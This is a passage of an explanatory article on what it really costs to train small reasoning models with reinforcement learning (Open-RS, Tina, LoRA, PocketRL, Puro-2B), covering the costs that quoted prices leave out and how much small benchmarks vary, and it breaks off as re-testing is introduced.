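Two months later, Dang and Ngo applied GRPO to competition problems. Their Open-RS project is the $42 run that Raschka described, and it started from DeepSeek's distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model. They limited themselves to four Nvidia A40 GPUs, with 48 gigabytes of memory each, for 24 hours, or 96 GPU-hours at about $0.44 each.

Dang and Ngo prepared the problems much as Muennighoff and colleagues had for s1. They took that team's 59,029 questions, kept the mathematics problems with a clearly marked final answer, and removed those that were badly posed or trivial for the base model, which left 18,615. They also filtered 40,315 problems from the DeepScaleR project down to 21,044. The model generated six answers per problem and received rewards for a correct final answer and for putting its reasoning between the required markers.

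Dang and Ngo ran three experiments. The first used the 18,615 harder problems and allowed up to 4,096 tokens per answer. The second used 7,000 problems, including 1,000 easier ones, and allowed 3,584 tokens. The third used the same 7,000 but gave short correct answers a higher reward than long ones. The table shows the version of the model they chose from each experiment, with the scores they reported.

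| Model | Problems | Chosen at update | AIME 2024 | AMC23 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | – | – | 28.8 | 62.9 | 82.8 |
| Open-RS1 | 18,615, mostly hard | 100 | 30.0 | 70.0 | 83.8 |
| Open-RS2 | 7,000, mixed | 50 | 30.0 | 80.0 | 85.4 |
| Open-RS3 | 7,000, mixed, with length reward | 50 | 46.7 | 72.5 | 84.4 |

The paper's abstract gives the two best-known results, 80% on AMC23 and 46.7% on AIME 2024, in the same sentence, but they come from different models. Open-RS2 scored 80% on AMC23 but solved only 9 of the 30 AIME problems, while Open-RS3 solved 14 of them but scored lower on AMC23. On MATH-500, which has far more questions than the other two, none of the models gained more than 2.6 points. Later re-tests also failed to confirm some of the gains.

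The second experiment beat the first on AMC23, and Dang and Ngo credit the mixture of easy and hard problems. Their explanation is consistent with how the training works, since the model learns to answer correctly from problems where some attempts succeed and others fail, and a small model fails all six attempts at many of the hardest problems. However, they had also changed the source of half the problems and shortened the answer limit, and they report only one run of each experiment. In the third experiment, shorter correct answers get a higher reward than longer ones, so the model learns to be brief even from problems where all six answers are correct.

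In all three experiments, the model improved quickly and then developed problems. In the first, AMC23 accuracy fell below 60% after 200 updates, lower than before training, and the model began to write unreadable text and switch languages. In the second, accuracy declined after 150 to 200 updates. In the third, the model still mixed languages despite an added instruction to reply only in English. Dang and Ngo suspect the limit on answer length, because the base model had learned to write long traces and often ran out of space before reaching an answer. Correct reasoning that is cut off this way earns no reward for correctness. The program that checks the final answer also doesn't check the language of the reasoning. Dang and Ngo did not test these explanations separately.

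The best versions of the model came early, at update 50 in two of the three experiments, but both of those runs continued past update 200. At least three-quarters of the updates in those runs therefore contributed nothing to the published models. A team that knew when to stop could have paid much less than $42.

### Tina: training a small add-on instead of the model

The next drop in price came with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves the original weights frozen. A language model consists mostly of large tables of weights called matrices. For a matrix W with d rows and k columns, LoRA uses

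> W′ = W + BA

where B has d rows and r columns, A has r rows and k columns, and r, the rank, is small. Training changes only A and B. If W has 4,096 rows and columns, it contains 16.8 million weights, while A and B at rank 32 contain 262,144 between them, or 1.6% as many. B starts at zero, so the model initially behaves exactly as it did before. The pair of small matrices is called an adapter.

In *Tina*, Wang, Asilis and colleagues (2025) trained rank-32 adapters on the same 1.5-billion-parameter base model as Open-RS, reusing the training data of several earlier projects, including Open-RS. They ran everything on two Nvidia L40S GPUs at about $1 per GPU-hour. Both GPUs alternated between generating answers and training, whereas such runs often use an extra GPU to generate answers. The model generated four answers per problem. A full pass through the 7,000 Open-RS problems cost about $14.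 The widely quoted $9 covers training up to the best version and testing that version. The whole project cost $526.

The best Tina model was trained with the data and rewards of Open-RS2. The table shows the Tina model's percentage scores next to those Wang and colleagues measured for the base model.

| Test | Base model | Best Tina model (update 450) | Same run at update 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 23.3 | 43.3 | 20.0 |
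| AIME 2025 | 16.7 | 26.7 | 23.3 |
| AMC23 | 62.5 | 77.5 | 67.5 |
| MATH-500 | 82.6 | 87.0 | 84.2 |
| GPQA Diamond | 31.8 | 36.4 | 33.8 |
| Minerva (undergraduate science problems) | 30.2 | 32.7 | 29.4 |
| Average | 41.2 | 50.6 | 43.1 |

Fifty updates after its best result, the model solved 6 AIME 2024 problems instead of 13. It is unlikely to have lost that much ability so quickly, especially with such small adapters and a low learning rate (which controls how far each update moves the weights), so most of the drop is probably noise in the tests. Wang and colleagues tested the model every 50 updates and picked the best version by its scores on the same six tests, which favours lucky results. The 17 versions they tested average 46.0, which is still nearly 5 points above the base model, but about half of the headline gain of 9.4 points comes from choosing the luckiest or best-timed version.

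This noise also makes it hard to learn much from their comparisons of settings. Average scores stayed between 47.0 and 48.9 as the rank went from 4 to 64, and between 48.2 and 50.6 across datasets of 1,390 to 93,700 problems. Wang and colleagues note that the smallest datasets did about as well as the largest, and attribute this to data quality and diversity. A simpler explanation is that a short run uses only part of a large dataset, and all the runs gained roughly the same amount. Either way, several thousand problems appear to be enough for a run of this kind.

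It's also unclear how much of the saving came from LoRA. Tina took about 14 GPU-hours compared with 96 for Open-RS, but Tina used a newer type of GPU and generated four answers per problem instead of six. Wang and colleagues did not train the full model on the same equipment for comparison.

### Why a small adapter is enough

Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) made a cleaner comparison of LoRA with full training, covering a wide range of ranks and tuning the learning rate separately for each. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters reached the same peak accuracy with LoRA, even at rank 1, as with full training when reinforcement learning was done on two sets of mathematics problems. The company chose Llama because Alibaba had included mathematical data in Qwen's pretraining, which makes it harder to tell what reinforcement learning adds. A larger experiment with an 8-billion-parameter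 Qwen3 model gave almost identical learning curves for different ranks and for full training. Both kinds of training also produced longer traces with backtracking and checking.

Thinking Machines Lab explains why a small LoRA adapter is enough by counting bits of information. When a program marks an answer right or wrong, it supplies at most about one bit, however long the answer is. One of the company's runs used about 10,000 problems with 32 answers each, so the model could learn at most about 320,000 bits from the rewards. A rank-1 adapter for the Llama model has about 3 million parameters. Earlier research found that a network can store about two bits per parameter, so the adapter can hold about 6 million bits, far more than the task requires. By the same count, R1-Zero's training supplied about 5.3 million bits, and Thinking Machines Lab predicts that LoRA could replicate it.

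In supervised fine-tuning on a teacher's traces, by contrast, the student learns to predict every token, at roughly one bit per token, so a trace of 5,000 tokens can supply about 5,000 bits. Many of these bits concern wording irrelevant to solving the problem, but the student is trained on them too. In the company's supervised experiments, low-rank adapters kept up with full training at first and then fell behind as they ran out of capacity.

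The one-bit figure is an upper limit. A model that never earns a reward learns nothing, whatever the size of its adapter, for the same reason that a group of six wrong answers teaches it nothing. The argument shows only that an adapter has enough capacity, and experiments were needed to show that training can find good values for it. In those experiments, LoRA did worse when applied only to a transformer's attention layers, which combine information from different tokens, and its best learning rate was about ten times that of full training. Tina used the same learning rate as Open-RS, which trained all its weights, so Tina may have trained more slowly than necessary.

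In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) reduced the number of trained parameters much further. They replaced the adapter's matrices with fixed random patterns of change and trained only the strength of each pattern, sharing these numbers across many layers. After reinforcement learning on 13 numbers (26 bytes), a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 91% on the grade-school math problems of GSM8K. Supervised fine-tuning of 13 numbers reached 83%.

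The size of the GSM8K gain is uncertain because Morris and colleagues give the starting score as 76% in the text and 88.2% in their main results table. The results on harder problems are more informative. Training 196 parameters raised the model's average over six mathematics tests from 40.3% to 53.2%, which is 87% of the gain from full training (to 55.2%). The same number of parameters helped much less in a Qwen model that had specialised in mathematics but had no general instruction training. Its average rose from 37.2% to 43.7%, compared with 59.5% after full training. Llama models also needed larger updates than Qwen models. The minimum adapter size evidently depends on what the base model already does well, and Morris and colleagues suggest that Qwen's pretraining data may have included similar problems.

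Training fewer parameters does not reduce the price in proportion. Generating the answers takes as much computation as before because it uses the whole model, and the training program still has to pass error signals back through every layer. In full training, each weight matrix requires three multiplications of similar size per token, to compute the layer's output, to pass the error back to the previous layer, and to calculate the change to the matrix itself. LoRA nearly eliminates the third, so the training step needs slightly more than two-thirds as much computation. LoRA's larger benefit is that it reduces memory use, which determines how many processors a run needs and how expensive they have to be.

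### Where the memory goes

The last of the four projects, *PocketRL* (Chung and Du, 2026), aimed directly at reducing memory use. It trained a 7-billion-parameter model on a single RTX 5090, a consumer graphics card with 32 gigabytes of memory, using methods first found by an AI agent. The table gives the project's memory budget in gibibytes (GiB), each about 7% larger than a gigabyte, and counts only what stays in memory throughout the run.

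| What is stored | Standard training | PocketRL |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit weights for writing answers | 14.2 | Shared with training |
| 16-bit weights for training | 14.2 | 14.2 |
| 32-bit master copy of the weights | 28.4 | – |
| Rounding remainder | – | 3.0 |
| Optimizer state | 56.7 | 0.6 |
| Total | 113 | 18 |

Half of the standard total is the optimizer state. The optimizer is the part of the training program that turns gradients into changes to the weights. The usual optimizer, Adam, stores two running averages for every weight, one of the gradient and one of its square, both at 32 bits. LoRA avoids most of this storage by keeping running averages only for the adapter. PocketRL still trains every weight but compresses the gradient.

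The compression relies on a regularity in how gradients arise. For one layer of the network, the gradient is

> G = Σ gₜxₜᵀ

where the sum runs over all tokens in the batch, xₜ is the list of numbers that enters the layer at token t, and gₜ measures how the layer's output should change there. Every row of G is therefore a weighted sum of the inputs xₜ. These inputs are far from random. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model that Chung and Du examined, 128 directions captured 68% of the inputs' total squared size, although a typical layer has well over a thousand inputs. If the inputs mostly lie along a few directions, the gradient often does too.

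PocketRL finds such directions by mixing the inputs at random many times and extracting the directions that span the mixtures. It then works with the compressed gradient

> S = GQ

where the 128 columns of Q are the chosen directions. The program computes S directly and never needs to store G. It keeps the optimizer's first running average in compressed form, reduces the second to one number per row, and expands the result to full size when it changes the weights. Every eight updates it chooses new directions, because the inputs shift as the model learns. Over a whole run the weights can therefore change along many more directions than in LoRA, where the rank of the adapter limits the total change.

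The chosen directions kept 45% of the gradient's squared size, while random directions, which an earlier method called LoGRA uses, kept 7%. When Chung and Du replaced PocketRL's directions with random ones and changed nothing else, the smaller model's MATH-500 score dropped from 68.2% to 55.4%. But LoGRA also controls the size of each update, and with that control it scored nearly as well as PocketRL, averaging 32.5% over six tests at 1.5 billion parameters, compared with PocketRL's 32.9%. Much of the damage from random directions seems to come from unstable training, which LoGRA can prevent by controlling update size.

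### Keeping updates that are too small to store

Standard training applies updates to a 32-bit master copy of the weights, because rounding to 16 bits after each update would erase small changes. The weights are rounded only when the model needs to run. The usual 16-bit training format has only two or three significant digits, and near 0.02, neighbouring values are about 0.00012 apart. The cheap runs use a learning rate of one millionth, so a typical update changes a weight by about 0.000001, less than a hundredth of that gap. Without the 32-bit copy, the computer would round the result back to the old value and the update would have no effect.

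PocketRL stores only the part that rounding would lose. Each weight has a four-bit counter that measures the lost amount in sixteenths of the gap between neighbouring values. In the example, one update is worth about 0.13 of a sixteenth, still too small for the counter to record exactly, so the program raises the counter by one with a probability of 13%, which gives the right amount on average. Once the counter reaches about half the gap, the weight moves to the next value.

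The counter takes half a byte per weight, compared with four bytes for the master copy. The 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 69.1% on MATH-500 with the counter, about as well as with a full master copy, and 60.9% without it. PocketRL also uses the same set of 16-bit weights to write answers and to train, whereas most public software keeps two sets.

With the smaller model, LoRA and PocketRL's compression both scored 68.8% on MATH-500 when each used the best learning rate that Chung and Du tried for it. At 7 billion parameters, however, LoRA ran out of memory on the single card at the same rank.

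### What $4.71 buys

For the main run, Chung and Du used Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which Alibaba had pretrained heavily on mathematics but had not trained on R1's long traces. They took 8,552 problems from the three hardest levels of the MATH collection. In each of 500 updates, the model wrote eight answers to each of 16 problems, for a total of 64,000 answers. The run took 7.3 hours and cost $4.71, at an average rental price of $0.645 per hour.

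They repeated the run three times from different random starting points and compared the average result with the results of six models that other teams had trained from the same base model. The scores are averages over eight sampled answers per question, so they vary less than the single-attempt scores of Open-RS and Tina.

| Model | Average over six tests | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | Estimated training cost |
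|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 13.4 | 10.8 | 30.2 | – |
| PocketRL | 43.0 | 23.9 | 79.9 | $4.71 |
| Uncompressed training with the same software | 40.1 | 22.2 | 76.1 | $46.42 |
| Oat-Zero | 45.0 | 35.4 | 79.4 | $112 |
| ExGRPO | 45.2 | 25.8 | 82.7 | $944 |
| Average of the six released models | 42.1 | 24.0 | 77.7 | $598 |

PocketRL matched the average score of six released models at less than 1% of their average cost, $598. Two of the six did better than PocketRL, at estimated costs of $112 and $944. The cheapest cost an estimated $54 and averaged 38.3%. Some of the teams behind the six models were studying new training methods and had no reason to save money, so the $598 average is weak evidence of what such training had to cost.

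Part of the gain of nearly 30 points over the base model came from reinforcement learning making the model more reliable on problems it could often solve already. The base model scores 30.2% on MATH-500 when it picks tokens at random, as this test requires, but 50.0% when it always picks the most likely token.

Surprisingly, uncompressed training did worse than compressed training. Chung and Du suggest that compression filters out some of the noise in the rewards. The single learning rate they used throughout may instead have suited their method better. To judge the price, we only need to know that compression did no visible harm.

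Chung and Du also trained a 27-billion-parameter model, Qwen3.8-27B, on four of the same cards. The 100 updates took 9.1 hours and cost $23.53. The six-test average rose from 47.9% to 64.7%, and the MATH-500 score from 80.8% to 94.3%. The tests allowed only 3,000 tokens per answer, which is short for a recent model of this size. Answers that ran past the limit counted as wrong, so the model may have improved partly by learning to finish in time. Still, the experiment shows that a few consumer cards can now run reinforcement learning on a model nearly as large as the ones used in s1 and LIMO.

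### Where the savings came from

The next table sets the runs side by side. For Open-RS and Tina it shows a full pass through the 7,000 problems.

| Run | Base model | Hardware | GPU-hours | Answers written | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyZero | Qwen2.5 3B | 2 GPUs | – | – | under $30 |
| Open-RS | DeepSeek's distilled 1.5B | 4 A40s | 96 | 42,000 | $42 |
| Tina | DeepSeek's distilled 1.5B | 2 L40S | 14 | 28,000 | $14 |
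| PocketRL, 7B | Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 1 RTX 5090 | 7.3 | 64,000 | $4.71 |
| PocketRL, 27B | Qwen3.8 27B | 4 RTX 5090s | 36 | 12,800 | $23.53 |

The price fell from Open-RS onwards because the later runs needed fewer GPU-hours. Open-RS had a lower rate per GPU-hour than either of the later projects. PocketRL's low memory use also helped by allowing it to run on a cheaper card. Running 100 updates of the 7-billion-parameter model cost $4.99 on a rented H100 and $1.40 on the RTX 5090, which took slightly longer. The cheapest alternative software that Chung and Du tested needed two RTX 5090s and cost $6.42 for the same work.

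The length of the answers also affects the cost. A thousand answers cost about $1 in Open-RS and 7 cents in PocketRL's 7-billion-parameter run, even though PocketRL's model is almost five times as large. But the Open-RS model typically wrote 2,000 to 3,500 tokens per answer in its second experiment, while PocketRL's base model averaged about 1,100. After training, PocketRL's model used about 600 on MATH-500.

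Short answers are cheap to produce, but they probably limit what the model can do on hard problems. PocketRL's 7-billion-parameter model scored 23.9% on AIME 2024 after training. DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter distilled model scored 28.8% in Dang and Ngo's comparison, before they had trained it. The gap of about five points is only a rough guide because the two tests used different settings, including a 3,000-token limit for PocketRL. Still, the smaller model had already learned from R1 to write long reasoning traces, in training that DeepSeek paid for, and PocketRL's $4.71 run did not make up for that.

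## What does the quoted price leave out?

The $4.71 for PocketRL covers the rent of one graphics card and nothing else. Most prices for cheap reasoning models are similar. They state a marginal cost, which is the compute for the final successful run, given everything that already exists. A full account would have at least six layers:

- the final run
- evaluation, including the tests that decide which version to publish
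- failed runs and the search for good settings
- data, including any reasoning traces from a teacher model
- the base model, and the teacher if there is one
- salaries

The next table shows what some well-known prices cover. For comparison, it includes DeepSeek's R1 and the model it was built on, as well as Puro-2B, a 2-billion-parameter model that Luo, Cui and colleagues (*Puro-2B*, 2026) pretrained from scratch on consumer graphics cards. Rates marked "implied" are the price divided by the GPU-hours.

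| Run | GPU-hours | Rate per GPU-hour | Quoted price | What the price covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PocketRL, 7B | 7.3 | $0.65 | $4.71 | Final run |
| s1 | 6.9 | $0.87 to $7.21 (implied) | $6, about $20 or under $50 | Final run |
| Tina, best version | 9 | $1.00 | $9 | Final run up to the best version, and one evaluation |
| Tina, whole project | 526 | $1.00 | $526 | Every experiment in the paper, with evaluation |
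| Open-RS | 96 | $0.44 | $42 | Final run |
| Sky-T1 | 152 | $2.96 (implied) | $450 | Final run |
| Puro-2B | 22,514 | $0.31 | $6,891 | Final pretraining run |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 147,000 | $2.00 | $294,000 | Final runs for R1-Zero and R1, and GPU time for fine-tuning data |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2,788,000 | $2.00 | $5.6 million | Training of the finished model, including pretraining |

None of these prices includes salaries. At a modest $50 an hour, a researcher costs an employer $400 a day, almost ten times the price of the Open-RS run. For the smallest projects, labour is almost certainly the largest expense.

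Even the GPU-hours of a single run depend on whether a team counts the time it used or the time it reserved. Someone renting the processors pays for the reserved time. *Self-Improving Long-Horizon Reasoning by Learning Summaries from Local Continuations* (2026) reports both for each of five small training runs, which took between 8 and 18 H100 GPU-hours. In the main mathematics run, the team reserved 809 GPU-seconds per training step, 13% more than the average of 715 it used. In the other four runs, the difference ranged from under 2% to about 8%.

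### One run of s1 at three prices

The s1 training run by Muennighoff and colleagues took 6.9 GPU-hours on H100s. The $6 price comes from notes by Tim Kellogg that the programmer Simon Willison shared in a blog post. Press reports gave two other figures for the same run, about $20 and under $50.

The GPU-hours are the same in each case, so the prices of $6, $20 and "under $50" imply hourly rates of $0.87, $2.88 and at most $7.21. Luo and colleagues use $3.25 an hour as the rental price of an H100 in 2026, at which the run would cost $23, compared with $14 at DeepSeek's assumed $2. About $20 is therefore realistic, $6 looks too low for ordinary rental, and "under $50" is a safe upper limit.

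Neither the $6 nor the $50 figure includes the cost of the data, which matters more than the difference between them. Gemini wrote traces for about 54,000 questions. If the traces averaged 5,000 tokens, they totaled about 270 million, and each dollar charged per million tokens would add $270 to the bill. The two Qwen models then made about 100,000 attempts at the questions for the difficulty filter. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet compared each attempt with the reference solution and sorted questions by subject.

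The final thousand examples are free to download, so someone repeating the run pays for none of this. A team that needs examples for a new subject must pay for them, and the fees for the teacher model can easily exceed the cost of training. *Rec-R1* (2025), a paper on recommendation systems, reports that fine-tuning a model on data written by OpenAI's GPT-4o cost about $15.60 in total. Reinforcement learning, which needed no teacher, matched the result after 210 seconds on two A100 GPUs, for $0.48.

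### What it costs to find the best version

The $9 price quoted for Tina covers $8 for training and $1 for testing the best version. But Wang and colleagues had to test the other versions to find the best one, which brought the cost of testing to $17. Training cost $14 in total, so the whole run cost $31. Testing cost more than training, but the quoted price includes only $1 of the $17 spent on it.

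The $526 for the whole project is 58 times the headline price:

| Part of the project | Training | Evaluation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five main models | $213 | $62 | $275 |
| Comparisons of datasets, algorithms and settings | $183 | $62 | $245 |
| Re-testing other teams' models | – | $6 | $6 |
| All experiments | $396 | $130 | $526 |

Wang and colleagues deserve credit for publishing this breakdown, since few low-cost projects do. Even $526 is low for a project of this kind, because they avoided an expensive search by taking most of their settings from the earlier Open-RS and OpenR1 projects. The figure excludes what other researchers had already spent to find settings that worked.

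### Failed attempts

Quoted prices rarely include failed runs, which use as much compute per hour as successful ones. *CantoneseLLM v2* (Cheng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) is unusual in reporting them. It describes training two Qwen3 models, with 8 and 30 billion parameters, to reason in Cantonese. The successful reinforcement learning runs took 1,697 GPU-hours. Three failed attempts at the larger model added about 775, raising the total by 46% to 2,472. At $2 per GPU-hour, that raises the bill from about $3,400 to $4,900.

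The first failure was hard to spot because, after 115 updates, the model had reached a higher reward on held-out problems than any later attempt would. But the variety of its answers, measured as entropy, had fallen by 82%, leaving it little room to explore and improve. In the second attempt, Cheng and colleagues corrected for a mismatch between the software that generated the answers and the software that trained the model on them, but entropy still fell by 54%. The third attempt ran out of memory after two updates. The fourth, with a lower learning rate and a looser limit on raising the probability of good answers, completed all 300 updates.

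The total of 2,472 GPU-hours is still incomplete. Before the main stage, the team had the larger model generate about 97,000 answers to find problems of suitable difficulty, more than the 57,600 it generated during the successful main run. The completed training runs alone add up to 1,697 GPU-hours, so the published total must exclude this screening.

GPU-hours leave out other costs of the project. In an earlier stage, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash graded about 487,000 answers from the two models, and Votee AI paid for the team's use of such commercial models. Google supplied the processors for the continued pretraining. Access to hardware mattered as much as price. One stage of training the larger model ran out of memory on 16 GPUs, and the team could finish it only because 32 happened to be free on a shared university cluster.

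The unreported share can be even larger in research on new methods. *DeepLoop* (2026), which studies transformers that pass text through the same layers several times, reports experiments that took about 3,700 GPU-hours. Exploratory work that the paper leaves out took about 7,000 more, so a price based on the published experiments would cover only about a third of the compute.

AI agents now do some of this exploratory work, and they also cost money. An agent first found the methods behind PocketRL, but the $4.71 covers only using them. *Human-Steered Recursive Improvement in a Month-Long Virtual Cell Research Campaign* (2026) describes a project in which agents worked on a biology problem for a month, at an estimated cost of $7,703. This included $4,040 for GPU time and $3,339 for the DeepSeek models. The figures are a poor guide to what PocketRL's own search cost, because the two projects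 differ in field and length, but they show that agents can cost nearly as much as the experiments.

### The models beneath a $42 run

Including the cost of data and failed runs can make a small quoted price ten or a hundred times higher, and including the base model adds far more. The full cost of Open-RS, for example, includes Alibaba's pretraining of the small model and DeepSeek's work on the teacher model.

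DeepSeek's total of 147,000 GPU-hours for R1 leaves out earlier trials on a 30-billion-parameter model, which DeepSeek ran on older processors before attempting the full-size run. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, the total covers training R1-Zero for 198 hours on 512 H800 processors, training R1 for about 80 hours on the same number, and creating the fine-tuning data, which took 5,000 GPU-hours.

V3, the model R1 was built on, cost far more to train than R1's quoted price. *DeepResearchEval* (2026) quotes DeepSeek's reported figure of 2.788 million H800 GPU-hours for the full training of V3, which comes to about $5.6 million at $2 per GPU-hour. R1's $294,000 covers only about 5% of the combined GPU-hours, so it is a marginal cost, like the $42 for Open-RS.

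For models whose developers do not publish GPU-hours, Luo and colleagues estimate the number of operations as

> C = 6ND

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. They then assume that an H100 runs at 70% of its maximum speed. Few training runs are that efficient, so the result is closer to a minimum than a typical cost. The table below applies the same method to the distillation step, using the 4.3 billion tokens of R1's samples and two to three passes through them.

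| What went into Open-RS | Who paid | GPU-hours | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining of Qwen2.5-1.5B (estimate) | Alibaba | 66,700 | $217,000 |
| Training of DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek | 2,788,000 | $5,576,000 |
| R1-Zero | DeepSeek | 101,000 | $203,000 |
| R1 | DeepSeek | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Fine-tuning data | DeepSeek | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| Fine-tuning the small model on R1's samples (estimate) | DeepSeek | 31 to 47 | $100 to $150 |
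| Reinforcement learning | Dang and Ngo | 96 | $42 |

The total is about $6.1 million, and Dang and Ngo's run accounts for less than a thousandth of one percent of it. The table uses $3.25 per GPU-hour for the two estimates and $2 for DeepSeek's reported hours. The table leaves out Alibaba's additional mathematics pretraining. It also slightly overstates how much of V3's training R1 depended on, because R1 was built from V3's base version rather than the finished model.

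Once R1 had generated its samples, using distillation to turn Alibaba's small model into a reasoning model cost perhaps $150 in compute. More than 90% of the total cost had gone into training V3. The largest expense behind a small reasoning model can therefore be training a very large model that the small model's users never run.

The $5.6 million figure for V3 is the number of GPU-hours multiplied by an assumed rental price, so it leaves out salaries and earlier experiments. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) repeats an estimate that V3 cost a fiftieth as much as comparable models. That comparison would be fair only if the figures for the other models left out the same expenses.

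### Pretraining on a small budget

Pretraining a small model no longer needs a large company's budget. Luo and colleagues trained Puro-2B on 1.4 trillion tokens in 17.6 days, on 24 and later 96 RTX 5090 cards. They compared it with similar models on 15 sets of questions covering mathematics, programming, reasoning and general knowledge. Even a shorter run, costing about $4,400, produced a model that scored slightly higher than Alibaba's older Qwen2-1.5B.

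| Model | GPU-hours | Estimated cost | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puro-2B, shorter run | 14,262 (RTX 5090) | $4,370 | 55.5 |
| Puro-2B | 22,514 (RTX 5090) | $6,891 | 57.8 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 25,939 (H100) | $84,302 | 55.1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 66,700 (H100) | $216,776 | 60.7 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 221,184 (H100) | $718,848 | 65.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 460,000 (H100) | $1,495,000 | 52.2 |

Luo and colleagues estimate that using 8-bit arithmetic for most of the calculations made training 1.34 times as efficient, and that a newer optimizer saved about 16% of the compute. They also estimate that putting the better data late in training and averaging the last few versions of the model had a larger effect, equivalent to a 2.4-fold saving. They measured these effects separately, so multiplying them would not give a reliable total.

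The savings from cheap hardware are harder to assess because the table prices hardware in two ways. Luo and colleagues price an RTX 5090 at $0.31 per hour by spreading the cost of their own machines and electricity over five years. For the other models, the table uses public rental prices, which include the provider's profit. PocketRL paid $0.645 per hour to rent the same card, and at that rate Puro-2B would cost about $14,500. If H100s cost $2 per hour instead of $3.25, Qwen2.5-1.5B would cost about $133,000. With both changes, Qwen2.5-1.5B would cost about 9 times as much as Puro-2B, down from 31 times.

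Puro-2B's price also covers only the final run. Luo and colleagues say it excludes data preparation, trial experiments, failed runs, evaluation and labour. The excluded work includes five other versions of the second training phase, which they ran to measure how performance changes with budget. These versions used about 1.86 trillion tokens in total and, at their rates, cost roughly $9,800, more than the final run. An investment firm, Yanfu Investments, provided GPU time for the research.

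Luo and colleagues trained Puro-2B's weights from scratch, but they relied on models that others had paid for. They decided which data to include by training Alibaba's small Qwen3-0.6B model on samples from different sources and comparing the results, and some of the training text was written by other language models. They have not checked the whole training collection for overlap with the test questions, so the comparison of scores is also somewhat uncertain.

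Mistakes are more expensive in larger runs. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* describes restarting a pretraining run after a trillion tokens. The company trained SmolLM3-3B on about 11 trillion tokens, at an estimated $65,000 per trillion. At that rate, one such restart would cost more than nine times as much as Puro-2B's entire final run.

Smaller sums can also pay for training a model from scratch, but not a strong one. Nanochat, researcher Andrej Karpathy's public training program, can produce a model slightly better than OpenAI's GPT-2 of 2019 in three hours on eight H100s for about $73, according to a note that Willison (2026) published. Fortune (2025) reported that Karpathy told followers a nanochat model trained for about $1,000 can solve simple mathematics and programming problems. In *Training a 2.7B MoE from scratch for $200*, a group of volunteers describe taking turns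 on single rented GPUs to pretrain a 2.7-billion-parameter model for about $180 to $260. They had enough compute for only 5.4 billion tokens, compared with Puro-2B's 1.4 trillion.

At the upper end, *Speedrunning GPT3* describes a 4-billion-parameter model that comes close to the accuracy of OPT-175B, a much larger, older model, on multiple-choice questions. Its main run took about 1,600 hours on Nvidia's newer B300 processors. The run cost $5,600 at the discounted rate for processors the provider can take back at any time, or $10,000 at the normal rate.

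None of these projects produced a model comparable to the cheap reasoning models. After fine-tuning on mathematics and programming examples, Puro-2B reached 76% on GSM8K, whose grade-school problems are far easier than those on the AIME. The $73 model is perhaps the most useful comparison, because it cost more than the Open-RS run. On that sort of budget, training from scratch produces a model at the level of 2019, while starting from DeepSeek's weights produces one that can solve some AIME problems.

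### Who pays which price

For someone who can download the base model, the marginal cost is the right figure. A student who wants a model like Open-RS can get the distilled model and the training problems for free, and DeepSeek's spending on R1 doesn't add to the student's bill. There is also no obvious way to assign part of that spending to one small model. If a thousand teams build on the same weights, adding $6.1 million to each team's price would count the same money a thousand times.

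Even this student may need to spend more than the lowest published price of $9. If the Tina run were repeated from a different random starting point, it could reach its best result at a different update, and several versions would have to be tested again to find it. The $31 for the full run with all its tests is a safer budget. Anyone changing the method, the subject or the base model should also expect some failed runs.

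The marginal cost is a poor guide to what someone without a suitable base model or teacher would have to spend. Cheng and colleagues could download Qwen3, but they found no open-weight model that wrote colloquial Cantonese and could serve as a teacher, so they had to rely mostly on machine-translated traces, which were often short. Fine-tuning on a mixture that included these traces lowered the larger model's average benchmark score by 12.5 points. After further training, mostly reinforcement learning, the model came within 1.2 points of its earlier score and reasoned in Cantonese. At $2 per GPU-hour, the reinforcement learning for the two models, including failed attempts, cost roughly a hundred times as much as the Open-RS run. The missing teacher explains only part of the difference, because the models were also larger.

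A developer without access to open weights would also have to pay for a base model, though not necessarily as much as Alibaba did. Puro-2B suggests that such a developer could now pretrain a model close to Qwen2.5-1.5B for $7,000 to $15,000, plus the cost of preparing the data and getting the method to work. The teacher is much harder to replace. V3 and R1 account for about 96% of the $6.1 million in costs behind Open-RS, and Puro-2B's results don't show that a model of their ability can be rebuilt for a few thousand dollars.

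## Do the reported gains survive re-testing?

Dang and Ngo reported that $42 of reinforcement learning raised a small model's AIME 2024 score from 28.8% to 46.7%. When another team tested the same trained model ten times, it averaged 29.7%. Several other reported gains have shrunk on re-testing, though some have held up. Reported gains can be unreliable partly because the usual tests are very small. Teams have also measured starting scores badly, used test questions that the base model had probably seen in pretraining, and relied on training software with undetected bugs.

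### How much a score on 30 questions can vary

Suppose a model has probability p of solving each of n questions. The standard error of its score, which is the typical distance between one run's result and the model's true ability, is

> √(p(1 − p) / n)

For a model that solves 30% of problems, the standard error on the 30-question AIME is 8.4 points, so the model will often score between 22% and 38%. Two models of this same ability, tested separately, will typically score about 12 points apart. On MATH-500, the standard error for a model that solves 85% of problems is only 1.6 points.

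Averaging over many runs removes the part of this error that comes from random variation between a model's attempts. It leaves the part that comes from testing on a small sample of the questions the examiners could have set, because every run uses the same 30.

In ten runs on AIME 2024, DeepSeek's distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 28.7%, with a standard deviation of 4.8 points between runs. That average has a standard error of 1.5 points (4.8/√10) as an estimate of the model's performance on these 30 questions. The standard error rises to about 7 points for AIME-style problems in general, because the choice of questions alone contributes 6.7 points. Some of the error from the choice of questions cancels when two models are compared on the same test, because the same problems tend to be hard for both.

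Averaging also can't correct a mistake that affects every run, such as an unsuitable prompt. It doesn't show whether the team was lucky in training either, because all the runs test the same weights.

### What happened when others tested the models

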